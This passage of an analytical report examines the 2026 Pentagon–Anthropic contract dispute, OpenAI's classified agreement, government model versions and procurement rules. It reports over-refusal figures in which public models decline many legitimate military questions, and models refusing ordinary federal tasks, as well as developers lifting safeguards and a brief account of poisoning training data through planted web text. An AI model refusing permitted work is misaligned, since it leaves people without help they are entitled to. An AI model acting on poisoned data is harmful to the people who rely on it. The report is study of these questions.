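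Sophia Goodfriend, a Cambridge researcher quoted by The Intercept, described the engineers as "working in lockstep" with the department. The contracts support the claim that the parties planned to work this way, but they are much weaker evidence that the engineers did. They are heavily redacted, and OpenAI's is the only one in the set for work on classified networks. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reports that two documents also mentioned "minimal refusal rates", but OpenAI and the Pentagon say these were drafts that did not make it into the final contract.

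### "Any lawful use" and Anthropic's two exclusions

On January 9, 2026, Hegseth issued an AI strategy that gave the department 180 days to put "any lawful use" language into its contracts for AI services. He also told the department to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". Tillipman reads that phrase as covering technical safeguards as well as contract terms. Hegseth justified the change by the need for speed, and argued that moving too slowly was riskier than "imperfect alignment". The General Services Administration, which buys for civilian agencies, has since proposed a similar rule.

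The Pentagon had asked Anthropic the previous fall to drop its restrictions for GenAI.mil, and the strategy turned that demand into a general policy. From December 4 to March 4, Amodei and Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, exchanged emails and draft contract language. Anthropic agreed to give up most of its restrictions but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

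Those concessions are probably the best evidence in the dispute that the Pentagon influenced Anthropic. The two sides clearly wanted different terms, and Anthropic moved most of the way toward the Pentagon's. However, this influence was on terms of use, and because the parties never signed the new contract, it is unclear how much would have changed in practice.

Anthropic presented its two exclusions as limits on what Claude could safely do. Amodei told the Pentagon that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. On surveillance, he argued that AI can do things existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. Anthropic also said that dropping the limits would betray its founding purpose. But it accepted that the military makes military decisions, said it had never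 objected to a particular operation, and repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

The reliability argument could stop applying as models improve, but the surveillance argument would mostly still apply because more capable models would make mass surveillance easier. This may be one reason why a compromise based on better testing would not have settled the matter.

The Pentagon argued that the law already limits what the military may do, and that a supplier should not add limits of its own. Hegseth called the exclusions an attempt to gain "veto power" over operations. Michael feared that Anthropic might alter or disable Claude if it thought the military had violated one of the company's limits. A commander who relies on a tool needs to know that it will work, and may not have time to resolve a contract dispute.

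One of Anthropic's attempts at compromise seems to have made this worse. According to Michael, the company's leaders said at a meeting on December 4 that the department could call them in real time to request an exception to Anthropic's rule. Michael later described the offer as a demand for an "approval role in the operational decision chain".

Michael also objected that an Anthropic executive, in a conversation with a software supplier, had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. Amodei told the department that the company had no objection to that use, and the executive's concern isn't in the court record. Even so, a buyer already worried about a veto had some reason to find the conversation alarming.

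### The ultimatum and the designation

At a meeting with Amodei on February 24, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said the Pentagon had many other suppliers who had never raised them. If Anthropic did not accept all lawful uses by 5 p.m. on February 27, he said, the Pentagon would declare it a supply-chain risk, a label that lets the department exclude a supplier on security grounds. He said the government might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to provide Claude without the restrictions.

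These threats are hard to reconcile as security policy, since one treats Claude as dangerous and the other treats it as indispensable. They make more sense as bargaining tactics, because both increase the pressure to agree.

That week the Pentagon also offered terms that used some of Anthropic's language on surveillance and autonomy, a person familiar with the talks told Bloomberg Government. Anthropic thought the wording would still let the department set the limits aside when it considered this necessary. Amodei publicly refused on February 26.

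The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave departments such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could do business with Anthropic. The formal designation followed on March 3. A day later, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

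### OpenAI's agreement and its revision

Hours after Hegseth's announcement, OpenAI announced its own agreement to put its models on the Pentagon's classified network. Sam Altman, its chief executive, later admitted that the deal was "rushed". OpenAI said the contract ruled out using its models for mass domestic surveillance, to direct autonomous weapons, or to make high-stakes automated decisions. It planned to run the models only in the cloud, where it could monitor them, and to have staff with security clearances work with the government.

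OpenAI publicly opposed the designation of its competitor Anthropic and asked the Pentagon to offer every developer the same terms. It said it did not know why Anthropic could not reach this deal.

Tillipman finds that the main difference is who interprets the limits. Anthropic wanted explicit prohibitions that it could enforce itself. OpenAI's agreement allowed any lawful use and defined the sensitive limits by reference to existing laws and Pentagon policies, which the Pentagon interprets. Suppose officials wanted to search commercially purchased location data for patterns in Americans' movements, and government lawyers approved. Under Anthropic's wording, the company could still object that this was mass surveillance. Under OpenAI's wording, the lawyers' approval would probably settle the contractual question, although OpenAI's filters might still block the request.

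The Pentagon accepted OpenAI's terms, which suggests it could tolerate language about surveillance and autonomous weapons as long as a supplier did not have the final say. But the two agreements are hard to compare fully because OpenAI published only parts of its contract.

OpenAI revised the agreement within days. On March 2, Altman announced new language barring the Pentagon from "intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans. The department also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would need a new agreement to use OpenAI's services. Tillipman warns that, because of the word "intentionally," the restriction might not cover information about Americans that the system produces incidentally during another task.

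Pressure from outside the Pentagon led to this revision. Hundreds of OpenAI and Google employees had signed a letter supporting Anthropic's position, and a boycott by ChatGPT users helped make Claude the most popular app in Apple's App Store. A developer's other customers can therefore influence at least the wording of a military contract when they learn about it and can switch to a competitor.

### Eight new agreements and the move away from Claude

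On May 1 the Pentagon announced further agreements for its classified networks. The War Department's official announcement, *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, lists eight companies: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. An early report, the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon signs deal with six top AI companies for classified work* (2026), counted six new deals plus one with Google. According to Breaking Defense (2026), the morning press release listed seven companies, and the Pentagon added Oracle later that day.

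The eight agreements give the Pentagon fewer than eight substitutes for Claude. Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle are important to it largely as cloud providers, and NVIDIA mainly sells chips. SpaceX (which supplies Grok through xAI), OpenAI and Google all have well-known frontier models. Reflection is a newer start-up that NVIDIA backs. Still, the Pentagon now had several suppliers for work it had previously given to one. Oracle (2026) described its agreement as "for lawful use", so the January standard seems to have become an ordinary condition of these agreements.

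The Pentagon had given its offices 180 days from March 5 to remove Anthropic's products. On September 10, about nine days after that period ended, Michael told reporters that roughly 90 percent of the classified work had moved and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. Vincent reports that Maven had switched months earlier. Michael said users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT better than Claude and found Grok faster than both. He is the official responsible for the switch, so he has an obvious reason to describe it favorably, and the Pentagon has not published test scores for the three models on the same tasks.

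### Two courts and two laws

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had used two laws for the designation. On March 26, Judge Rita Lin in California temporarily blocked the president's order, Hegseth's ban and the designation under one law. On April 8, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, refused to suspend the designation under the other. The court weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with military procurement during a war. Its decision left contractors unable to use Claude on defense contracts, according to MeriTalk.

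The final rulings also went in opposite directions.

| Issue | California district court, August 27 | D.C. Circuit, September 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Who must pose the risk of sabotage or manipulation | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Why the Pentagon acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
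| Whether Anthropic got a fair hearing | No, it had no notice or chance to respond beforehand | Yes, it got prompt notice and a chance to contest the decision |
| Result | For Anthropic on most claims | For the Pentagon, by two votes to one |

The wording of the laws explains part of the difference. An American company in a contract dispute fits more easily under "any person" than under "an adversary". But the courts also drew different conclusions from the same events.

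Lin stressed that Anthropic's restrictions had been in place for two years, during which the Pentagon gave the company a high security clearance and praised its work. Talk of a supply-chain risk began only after the dispute became public, and the memo justifying the designation included complaints about Anthropic's conduct in the press. Michael's email of March 4 made it even harder to believe that the Pentagon saw the company as a saboteur. Lin concluded that the Pentagon could choose another supplier but could not punish Anthropic for its speech.

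The appeals court's majority noted that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years without reprisal. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) quotes the majority's reasoning at length. The Pentagon had given Anthropic a contract in July 2025, kept negotiating after Amodei published an essay on AI weapons in January, and acted only when the talks failed. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she found that the statute didn't authorize the exclusion, and she did not decide the free speech question.

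The judges also differed over the technical risk. The Pentagon had first warned that Anthropic could interfere with Claude during an operation, but Anthropic presented undisputed evidence that it cannot access or change a model once the department has deployed it. Government lawyers then focused on whether a future version might contain hidden changes. Lin noted the government's concession that Claude itself was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

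Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that two of the three judges at the May appeal hearing treated that unpredictability as a reason to defer to the Pentagon. Unpredictability alone would count equally against the models that replaced Claude. The D.C. Circuit majority gave further reasons in its September opinion: Anthropic deliberately builds restrictions into Claude, these had stopped the model from performing government tasks more than once, and the disagreement over a military operation had left the department unsure what Claude would do.

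If Lin is right, a developer can refuse a Pentagon demand and criticize the department publicly, and should lose only the department's business. If the appeals court is right, the refusal itself can justify keeping the company out of other firms' defense contracts too. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports that Anthropic made much the same point when it asked the full appeals court to rehear the case.

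Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objects that the majority in the September ruling relied on a dictionary to interpret key points of the statute when Congress's own statements suggest that the law was aimed at other threats. CCIA, a technology trade association, argues in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling increases uncertainty for contractors. CCIA had joined a brief in the case, so it is not a neutral observer, but its members are among the companies that have to interpret the ban.

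As of November 2026, the September ruling stands, but the case is still open. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear it because that court has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are a small sample.

### How each side got its leverage

The Pentagon's leverage over Anthropic came mostly from Anthropic's other customers. Suppose a buyer provides 0.5 percent of a developer's revenue, and customers who provide another 20 percent want to keep that buyer happy. If a threat from the buyer gives each of those customers a 10 percent chance of leaving, the developer can expect to lose another 2 percent of its revenue, four times what the buyer pays.

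More than 100 companies contacted Anthropic with worries about the government's measures. One partner with a multimillion-dollar contract replaced Claude with a competitor's model in its work for the Food and Drug Administration, which has nothing to do with defense. Trade associations told the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California that their members did not know how to comply when Claude had helped produce products they were already selling.

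The appeals court's ruling preserves only part of this leverage. The law it applied lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier from its contracts and from subcontracted work on them. The law does not let it ban military contractors from all dealings with Anthropic, and Lin found Hegseth had no authority to impose such a ban. The loss that remains legally possible is therefore closer to the hundreds of millions of dollars in Rao's narrow estimate than to the billions in the broad one. The loss could still grow if nervous contractors drop Claude from products the ban doesn't affect.

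Anthropic had leverage because the Pentagon had relied on a single model for its classified work. The government called the company a danger but still needed six months to transition away from it, and the military reportedly kept using Claude in the war with Iran after the ban. Tillipman cites a Washington Post report that commanders were so dependent on Claude that the administration would have used government powers to keep it if Anthropic had tried to withdraw it. Michael has since called the reliance on one model a mistake, regardless of who was right in the dispute.

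This leverage gave Anthropic some time but not the contract terms it wanted, and it diminished as the Pentagon signed other suppliers and moved its work to them. A developer in this position can resist most effectively before its customer has arranged a replacement, which took the Pentagon about half a year.

Whether the treatment of Anthropic influenced other developers is less clear. Lin described it as an attempt to make a public example of the company, and OpenAI, Google and others accepted the lawful-use standard. But Google had dropped its weapons pledge a year earlier, and Hegseth told Amodei before the ban that other suppliers had raised no such concerns, so they might have accepted the standard anyway. OpenAI's case is more informative because OpenAI wanted limits similar to Anthropic's and settled for weaker control over them. Its drafts and internal messages from before and after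 the February 24 ultimatum could show whether the threat to Anthropic affected what it asked for.

The government remained interested in Anthropic's newest technology after the Pentagon excluded the company. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model for defensive cybersecurity work, and White House officials met Amodei to discuss working together on it. Around that time, news outlets reported that the National Security Agency, part of the Pentagon, had begun to deploy the model.

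## How large buyers change refusals, usage policies and model versions

The Pentagon and Anthropic fought over the wording of a contract, which is only one of several things that determine what a model will do for a user. A developer can also loosen a rule for one customer without changing its models, or retrain a model under the same rules. A large buyer's effect on what other customers get depends mainly on whether the developer changes the contract, the rules or the model.

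### Where a default is set

| Where the developer sets it | What it does | What it takes to change it for one buyer |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Teaches the model which requests to decline | A separate copy of the model |
| System instructions | Give the model text to read before the user's request | Different text for that customer |
| Filters | Block some requests or answers, using separate programs | Different settings for that customer |
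| Usage policy | Tells customers what they may do | An exception in the contract |

In training, a developer rewards the model for declining some requests and answering others. This changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, so everyone who uses the same weights gets the same refusal behavior. If one buyer wants different behavior, the developer has to train, test and maintain another copy. The other three are much cheaper to vary.

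A policy exception alone may not stop a model from refusing. A government analyst with written permission to ask about a terrorist group's methods may still get a refusal, because the model's training or a filter hasn't changed.

### The "minimal refusal rates" dispute

The clearest sign that the Pentagon wanted the model itself changed is a version of OpenAI's contract, labeled P00003, that The Intercept obtained through its records lawsuit. OpenAI's deliverables included testing and refining "OpenAI Mission Models", which the contract defines as models "designed for national security use cases and have minimal refusal rates".

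Biddle reports that The Intercept had requested only final, executed contracts, and nothing it received was labeled a draft. When the outlet asked whether this text was final, a Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon confirmed that it was the signed version. Hours later, after The Intercept had also contacted OpenAI, the lawyer told the outlet to disregard the confirmation. Days after that, the lawyer wrote that the document was not the final version and that the correct one would follow, but gave no date.

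OpenAI says the document looks like an earlier draft from the Pentagon. Its spokesperson said that the company rejected the language, that the department agreed to remove it, and that OpenAI "has never agreed" to such a clause. The Pentagon made the narrower statement that the phrase does not appear in any *active* contract with OpenAI.

If OpenAI's account is true, the Pentagon asked for a model that rarely declines requests, and OpenAI refused to promise one but kept the contract. That would be a modest example of a developer resisting a large buyer's specification. OpenAI's military models may still decline less often than ChatGPT, since a company can reduce refusals without promising to.

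If the lawyer's first answer was right, OpenAI committed in writing to supply such models, and its denial is false. The Pentagon's statement could still be true, because a later version of the contract could have replaced the clause. The word "minimal" gives no numerical limit, so it would be hard to say when OpenAI had met the requirement.

Another document, which both sides signed on February 6, 2026, indicates that OpenAI agreed to an expanded P00003 that day. If OpenAI's account is correct, those signatures must belong to a different text with the same label. The version signed on February 27 keeps the heading about testing and refining mission models, but the government redacted everything under it. The parties seem to have kept some work of this kind, whatever they called its goal. Releasing the redacted text would settle most of the dispute.

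Under either account, the Pentagon wanted a special version for itself. Nobody has alleged that it asked OpenAI to change the public ChatGPT.

### Government versions

Anthropic launched Claude Gov on June 5, 2025, seven months after partnering with Palantir and Amazon (SiliconANGLE, 2025). Anthropic limits these models to users in classified environments and says they went through the same safety testing as its other models. It also says they refuse less when handling classified information. An ordinary model might treat a document marked "secret" as a leak and decline to summarize it, which makes it useless to an analyst who has to read such documents. Anthropic has not said how much less the models refuse, or whether the change extends to requests about violence.

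ChatGPT Gov differs much less from the public product. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Gov* (2025) describes a version that an agency runs in its own Microsoft cloud, which makes it easier to meet government security and privacy requirements. It used GPT-4o, which was also OpenAI's flagship public model at the time, and the usual usage policies applied. In the announcement, OpenAI did not claim that ChatGPT Gov refused fewer requests than the public version.

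The changes are less clear on the Pentagon's unclassified systems, such as GenAI.mil. Axios's *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* reports that ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok were available on unclassified military systems and that their developers had lifted their "ordinary safeguards" there. Lifting them could mean anything from making a policy exception to retraining a model. One of Axios's sources thought permission for all lawful uses hardly mattered there, since people mostly wanted help with PowerPoint slides.

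OpenAI denied that it was supplying "guardrails off" or "non-safety trained models" for its classified deal, according to Built In's *Is OpenAI's Pentagon Deal as Safe as it Sounds?* It planned to use classifiers, small models that monitor a large one and can block it. The denial rules out a model with no safety training, but it is compatible with one that refuses far fewer requests than the public version. The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings* criticizes the company for never explaining what its "safety stack" contained.

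A version for one buyer can also come with stricter terms. Axios' *OpenAI, Pentagon add more surveillance protections to AI deal* (2026) reproduces the wording OpenAI added to its Pentagon deal in March 2026, which covers deliberate tracking of Americans through commercially acquired personal data. Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, doubted that the Pentagon would count building dossiers on citizens from such data as "surveillance". Carson co-founded a political group that Anthropic partly funds, but the contract does seem to leave "surveillance" undefined.

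### How often public models refuse military questions

Researchers have measured refusals in public models, though not in Claude Gov or OpenAI's mission models. For *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues, 2026), US Army veterans wrote 221 questions that soldiers might realistically ask and that a model was likely to refuse. The team put the questions to 31 public models and sorted the replies. The table shows results for some of the best-known models.

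| Public model | Answered | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 66.7% | 25.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 46.6% | 33.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 42.4% | 56.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 42.4% | 54.6% |
| Grok 4 | 42.1% | 45.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 39.2% | 45.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 12.5% | 87.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.2% | 95.2% |

Most of the remaining replies were evasive or blank. Claude Sonnet 4.5 returned nothing for 12.8 percent of the questions. FitzGerald and colleagues attribute these blanks to filters that a developer could remove fairly easily for a military customer. Grok 4.1 Fast answered 58.1 percent of the questions when set to reply directly and 16.6 percent when set to reason first.

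These rates are a poor guide to refusals in everyday military use, because the veterans chose questions that models were likely to decline. The researchers also work for EdgeRunner AI, which builds models for the military and benefits if public models look unsuitable.

Models rarely refused a different set of questions. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on 519 multiple-choice questions about the law of war, the rules of engagement and military ethics, including one on when an attack that will probably kill civilians is lawful. No model refused more than 1.7 percent of the questions, and the best chose the right answer about 95 percent of the time. However, Johns and colleagues had screened the questions for violent content, and picking the correct rule from three options is much less sensitive than explaining how to do something. A contract that promised "minimal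 refusal rates" would mean very little unless it specified which questions the rates applied to.

Neither set of results matches how the developers dealt with the Pentagon. Anthropic's public models answered far more of the veterans' questions than OpenAI's did, yet Anthropic was the company that refused the Pentagon's terms. How readily a public model discusses weapons is evidently a poor predictor of which contract terms its developer will accept.

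### When the usage policies changed

| Developer | Change | Date | Next major military arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Deleted its ban on "military and warfare" uses | January 2024 | Anduril partnership, December 2024 |
| Anthropic | Allowed exceptions for selected government agencies | June 2024 | Palantir and Amazon partnership, November 2024 |
| Meta | Made an exception for US national security agencies and their contractors | November 2024 | None of the July 2025 or May 2026 Pentagon agreements |

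Anthropic made its exceptions before its deal, and OpenAI and Google also made their changes before theirs. This order is consistent with a developer expecting military customers, but also with one changing its mind for other reasons and then finding a customer. Little money was available at the time. Fortune (2024) reported that much of the military's work with generative AI still consisted of small projects and tests, so if these companies were responding to demand, it was mostly demand they expected later.

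OpenAI's ban may also have restricted the military less than it appeared. According to OpenAI employees cited by TechRadar, the Pentagon had already used the company's models in 2023 through Microsoft, which sold them under its own policies. If so, deleting the ban brought OpenAI's rules closer to what Microsoft, its largest partner, was already doing. The intervals in the table are rough because private negotiations may have preceded any of the public dates. Emails between the companies and the Pentagon from the months before each change would be much better evidence of who asked for what.

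### Civilian buying rules

The federal government has also tried to influence defaults through its ordinary purchasing. In July 2025, President Trump's order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* required agencies to buy only language models that follow "unbiased AI principles". That December, the White House budget office issued guidance that requires documentation and disclosure from sellers and directs agencies to revise their buying policies, according to the law firm Crowell's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026).

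The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for civilian agencies, then proposed a standard contract clause. JD Supra dates the draft to March 6, 2026, a week after Hegseth's deadline for Anthropic. The draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), would have given the government a license to use a system for "any lawful Government purpose". It would have barred the system from refusing to produce an output because of the seller's "discretionary policies", but would not have required the seller to retrain the model or alter its weights.

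Suppose an agency asked a model to analyze people's social media posts and the model declined. Under the draft, the seller would apparently have had to switch off any filter that caused the refusal by enforcing the company's usage policy, but it could have left in place a refusal the model had learned in training. The government would have gotten the changes that are easiest for a developer to make, and only for its own use.

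GSA abandoned this approach. In June it replaced the broad license with one limited to the purposes of each contract. The final clause took effect on October 19, 2026, as a "class deviation", which lets the agency use it before formal rulemaking. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, sets out the main terms:

- The seller must use "reasonable efforts" to design, train and configure the model to prioritize accuracy and objectivity on factual questions.
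- The government may test the model for bias, safety and "unsolicited ideological content", and may suspend its use at any time.
- The seller must report within seven days any material change that reduces safety guardrails or makes the model less truthful.

When the clause applies, it overrides a seller's conflicting terms of service, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026). GSA cut the list of "unbiased AI principles" from the clause, but Trump's order still binds the agencies. In *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026), Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology warns that an official could still interpret "objectivity" broadly and use it to pressure a seller, but expects the shorter version to do much less harm.

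Hegseth wanted the Pentagon to have models free of constraints on lawful military uses, while GSA wants developers to report promptly if they loosen a model's guardrails. These opposing demands give a developer that sells to both a reason to keep separate versions.

Sellers also influenced these rules. Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia all objected to parts of the June draft (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). GSA received more than 75 comments that summer and made several changes that companies and outside experts had asked for. GSA sought public comment on a clause that would cover many suppliers, whereas the Pentagon negotiated privately with a handful of developers. That may help explain why GSA gave up its lawful-use language and the Pentagon kept its own.

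California's March 2024 guidelines for state purchases of generative AI mostly cover how an agency assesses a product's risks before buying it. Rules like these may affect which product a state chooses, but they do not involve asking the developer to change what a model refuses to do.

### Do changes for one buyer reach the public?

Most of the available evidence suggests that developers change refusals for large buyers in separate versions rather than in the models everyone else uses. Anthropic restricts Claude Gov to people who work in classified environments, and the ordinary Claude was still refusing some requests from the federal public-health agency in 2025. The consumer version of ChatGPT refused when The Intercept asked it to help prioritize targets for drone strikes, although OpenAI had by then agreed to supply the Pentagon's classified networks.

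The veterans' questions allow a rough test of whether the Pentagon's preferences spread to public models. If they had, GPT-5.2, released after the Pentagon's July 2025 agreements, should have refused less often than GPT-4.1, released before them, but its refusal rate was about 8 points higher. Gemini's Flash models from before and after the agreements answered exactly the same share of questions. Developers change many things between versions, so other changes could have hidden a small effect from the Pentagon. These models are also old by now, and the test would not detect anything that happened after OpenAI's classified deal.

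Procurement rules can also keep government and commercial versions separate. GSA's March draft would have reserved any customized model for the government and barred the seller from benefiting from it elsewhere without written permission. It also prohibited training on government data for other customers, and the June revision kept a ban on such training. Such restrictions limit the economies of scope that helped Chinese police suppliers sell commercial software. A developer could still reuse what its engineers had learned, such as how to distinguish a nurse's question about poisons from a poisoner's.

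Changes to written policy have reached more customers than changes to model behavior. OpenAI deleted its ban on military use for every customer, so a private company planning an army's supply routes no longer broke that rule. Meta and Anthropic kept their general rules and made exceptions for particular government users. OpenAI's deletion is the best example in this section of a change that reached the public, but there is no proof that the Pentagon caused it.

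The order on "woke AI" may be more likely than military demand to affect public models. A developer can give an agency special permissions through a line in a contract, but "reasonable efforts" to train a model for objectivity would affect its answers to everyone. Changing the shared model would usually be cheaper than training a separate one for federal agencies. Few private customers would object to more accurate answers, though they might well object if an administration's idea of objectivity were partisan. To detect this spillover, researchers could compare how successive public models answered the same political questions before and after July 2025. They would also need to know the developers' internal reasons for any change, because companies have a commercial interest in appealing to people of different politics.

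Influence in the other direction, from developers to buyers, is easier to document. OpenAI trained refusals into gpt-oss-20b, an open model for the general public, and they remained almost unchanged after EdgeRunner adapted it for military work. The original model refused 97.0 percent of the veterans' questions, and the adapted version refused 96.7 percent.

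## Whether large buyers increase or reduce safety work

Refusal rates measure how a model behaves, but they are weak evidence of how much work a developer puts into safety. Evidence of that effort is much better for some of the four kinds of safety work than for others.

### Reliability testing

DARPA was funding research on reliability well before the recent contracts. Its Explainable AI program aimed to help users understand why a machine-learning system made a particular decision. In *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models*, Druce, Niehaus and colleagues (2021) describe discovering how unreliable one system was when they tried to explain it. They had trained an agent to play the old video game Amidar, and it seemed to dodge enemies cleverly. Its score fell sharply when they removed the enemies or marked parts of the board as already visited. The agent had memorized good moves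 for familiar situations, so it had no general strategy to explain.

Varied training helped learning algorithms handle new versions of another game. After practicing on 10,000 versions, one algorithm could handle 90 percent of new ones and another 80 percent. The team also tested its explanations on people playing StarCraft II, a strategy game, with an AI helper. Players who saw the explanations got better at judging when to rely on the helper, and their scores rose. According to DARPA slides on the National Academies website, the program's user studies had 12,700 participants in total, though only 1,900 of them took part under supervision.

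Another DARPA program, Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD), studied attacks such as a sticker that makes a vision system mistake a tank for a school bus. The Pentagon requested $10 million for the program's final year, according to DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024). Intel led one team with Georgia Tech under a four-year, multimillion-dollar agreement. The Pentagon's testing office, DOT&E, lists free tools from researchers at IBM, Google Research, MITRE and elsewhere, including a platform for repeating tests of defenses and a toolbox for attacking and defending models.

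GARD produced testing tools that anyone could use, and DARPA passed some of them to the Pentagon's AI office. Its effect on frontier developers is much less certain. Google researchers helped write some of the algorithms, but there is no public evidence that GARD changed how Google or any other frontier developer tests language models. IBM had also released the first version of the toolbox in 2018, before the GARD teams started work.

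DARPA's larger totals are hard to interpret. DefenseScoop reports that DARPA has spent more than $2 billion since 2018 under a campaign called AI Next, but that campaign covers AI for national security in general. A further $310 million request for fiscal 2025 covered "trustworthy technology", which could include a lot of ordinary engineering.

The Pentagon has since put more emphasis on speed. In its January 2026 strategy (Department of War, 2026), Hegseth told officials to deploy the latest models within 30 days of public release and to make this a primary criterion for buying them. He listed testing and certification among the "blockers" to eliminate, and set up a board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not written into law. Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* quotes him as saying, "we are blowing up these barriers."

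The 30-day deadline probably threatens the Pentagon's own testing more than the developers', because it starts when a model is already public. But a developer that competes on delivery speed has little reason to add a long test for military use. Hegseth also ordered monthly reports on how fast the department deploys AI, but none on how often it fails. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts that people will then work on speed at the expense of reliability.

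Five months later, President Trump signed a memorandum with the opposite emphasis. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) requires national security agencies to ensure that the AI they adopt is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. It gave them 120 days to submit standard testing methods and called for a test range, if Congress provides the money. Officials can satisfy both orders if they can test a new model thoroughly in a month. If they can't, they have to prioritize one, and the Pentagon hasn't published the test results that would show which.

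### Security

The best evidence that a large buyer increased safety work comes from security. Without government customers, Anthropic would have had little reason to go through the long vetting for its facility clearance. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that the Pentagon's May 2026 agreements cover systems at Impact Levels 6 and 7, which can hold classified information. At those levels, a developer has to meet security requirements that an ordinary office customer wouldn't impose.

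NSPM-11 also directs agencies to help willing companies protect their most advanced models. The agencies may share intelligence about threats, help vet employees, attack systems jointly to find weaknesses, and strengthen data centers. They may also support security research "that the private sector cannot undertake alone". That condition makes the government less likely to pay for work a developer would have done anyway. So far this is a plan, with no public figures for what any company has received.

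Security on a classified network doesn't necessarily protect the developer's other systems. A thief who wants a model's weights could try the servers where the company trains it. The work of securing the classified network helps protect those servers only if engineers apply the same methods across the company.

Security work and risk can also increase together. Khlaaf and West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, point out that military models are often closely related to commercial ones, so weaknesses in one can carry over to the other. An attacker might, for instance, plant misleading text on websites that a developer uses for training. A defense department that hires 50 people to secure a system may still be less safe than if it had never connected the system.

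### Fewer limits for the buyer, more for others

The U.S. government has wanted weaker safeguards on its own use of AI and stronger ones on other people's. The Pentagon sought models without usage-policy constraints. It also at least proposed that OpenAI supply models with "minimal refusal rates". Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist of the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told Biddle the phrase probably meant "little or no safeguards".

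According to Westword, the White House objected when Anthropic wanted to give more organizations access to Mythos, its cybersecurity model. A June 2026 executive order then set up a voluntary process in which developers and the government jointly choose "trusted partners" for early access to models with advanced cyber capabilities. A&O Shearman's *Trump administration issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity* interprets this as giving the government a say in who gets such models first.

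These positions are consistent if officials trust themselves and worry about everyone else. They could also increase total work on safeguards. A developer that serves the military, selected companies and the public has to check who its users are, maintain different settings for each group, and stop people from bypassing them. It also loses revenue when it bans paying customers, so government pressure may lead it to enforce rules when doing so isn't profitable.

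Limits on access can reduce other safety work, however. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold models back from British testers so that it could first make sure U.S. systems were secure, according to *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), a Reuters story in Deccan Chronicle. Holding back an unreleased model could limit misuse, but it would also leave fewer independent experts to look for the model's faults.

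In *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), OpenAI says it had stayed out of classified work because its safeguards weren't ready, and had since been working hard on them. If this is accurate, the prospect of the contract led OpenAI to do more work on safeguards. But OpenAI published this account the day after it signed a very unpopular deal, and gave no figures for staff or spending.

NSPM-11 may make it harder for developers to fix a safeguard after delivery. It requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable or materially modify a military system without the government's knowledge and approval. Commanders have good reason to want this, but a developer that discovered a dangerous flaw in its model would have to wait for permission to correct the military's copy.

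### Alignment and oversight research

There is no direct public evidence that a defense contract has increased or reduced alignment and oversight research at any frontier developer. The developers haven't released the figures on staff, budgets and grants that a before-and-after comparison would need.

Even with good figures, the comparison would be difficult because Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI all signed contracts in July 2025, leaving no obvious group of similar companies without one. The payments were also so small next to Anthropic's revenue that any effect on staffing would be hard to see, as with the small buyer in the worked example on safety staff.

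The split of February 2026 offers a better test, because OpenAI took on classified work just as Anthropic lost it. Researchers could compare how many people each company then hired for alignment and how many papers it published. But Anthropic's revenue grew enormously that year, which could easily hide the effect of losing one customer.

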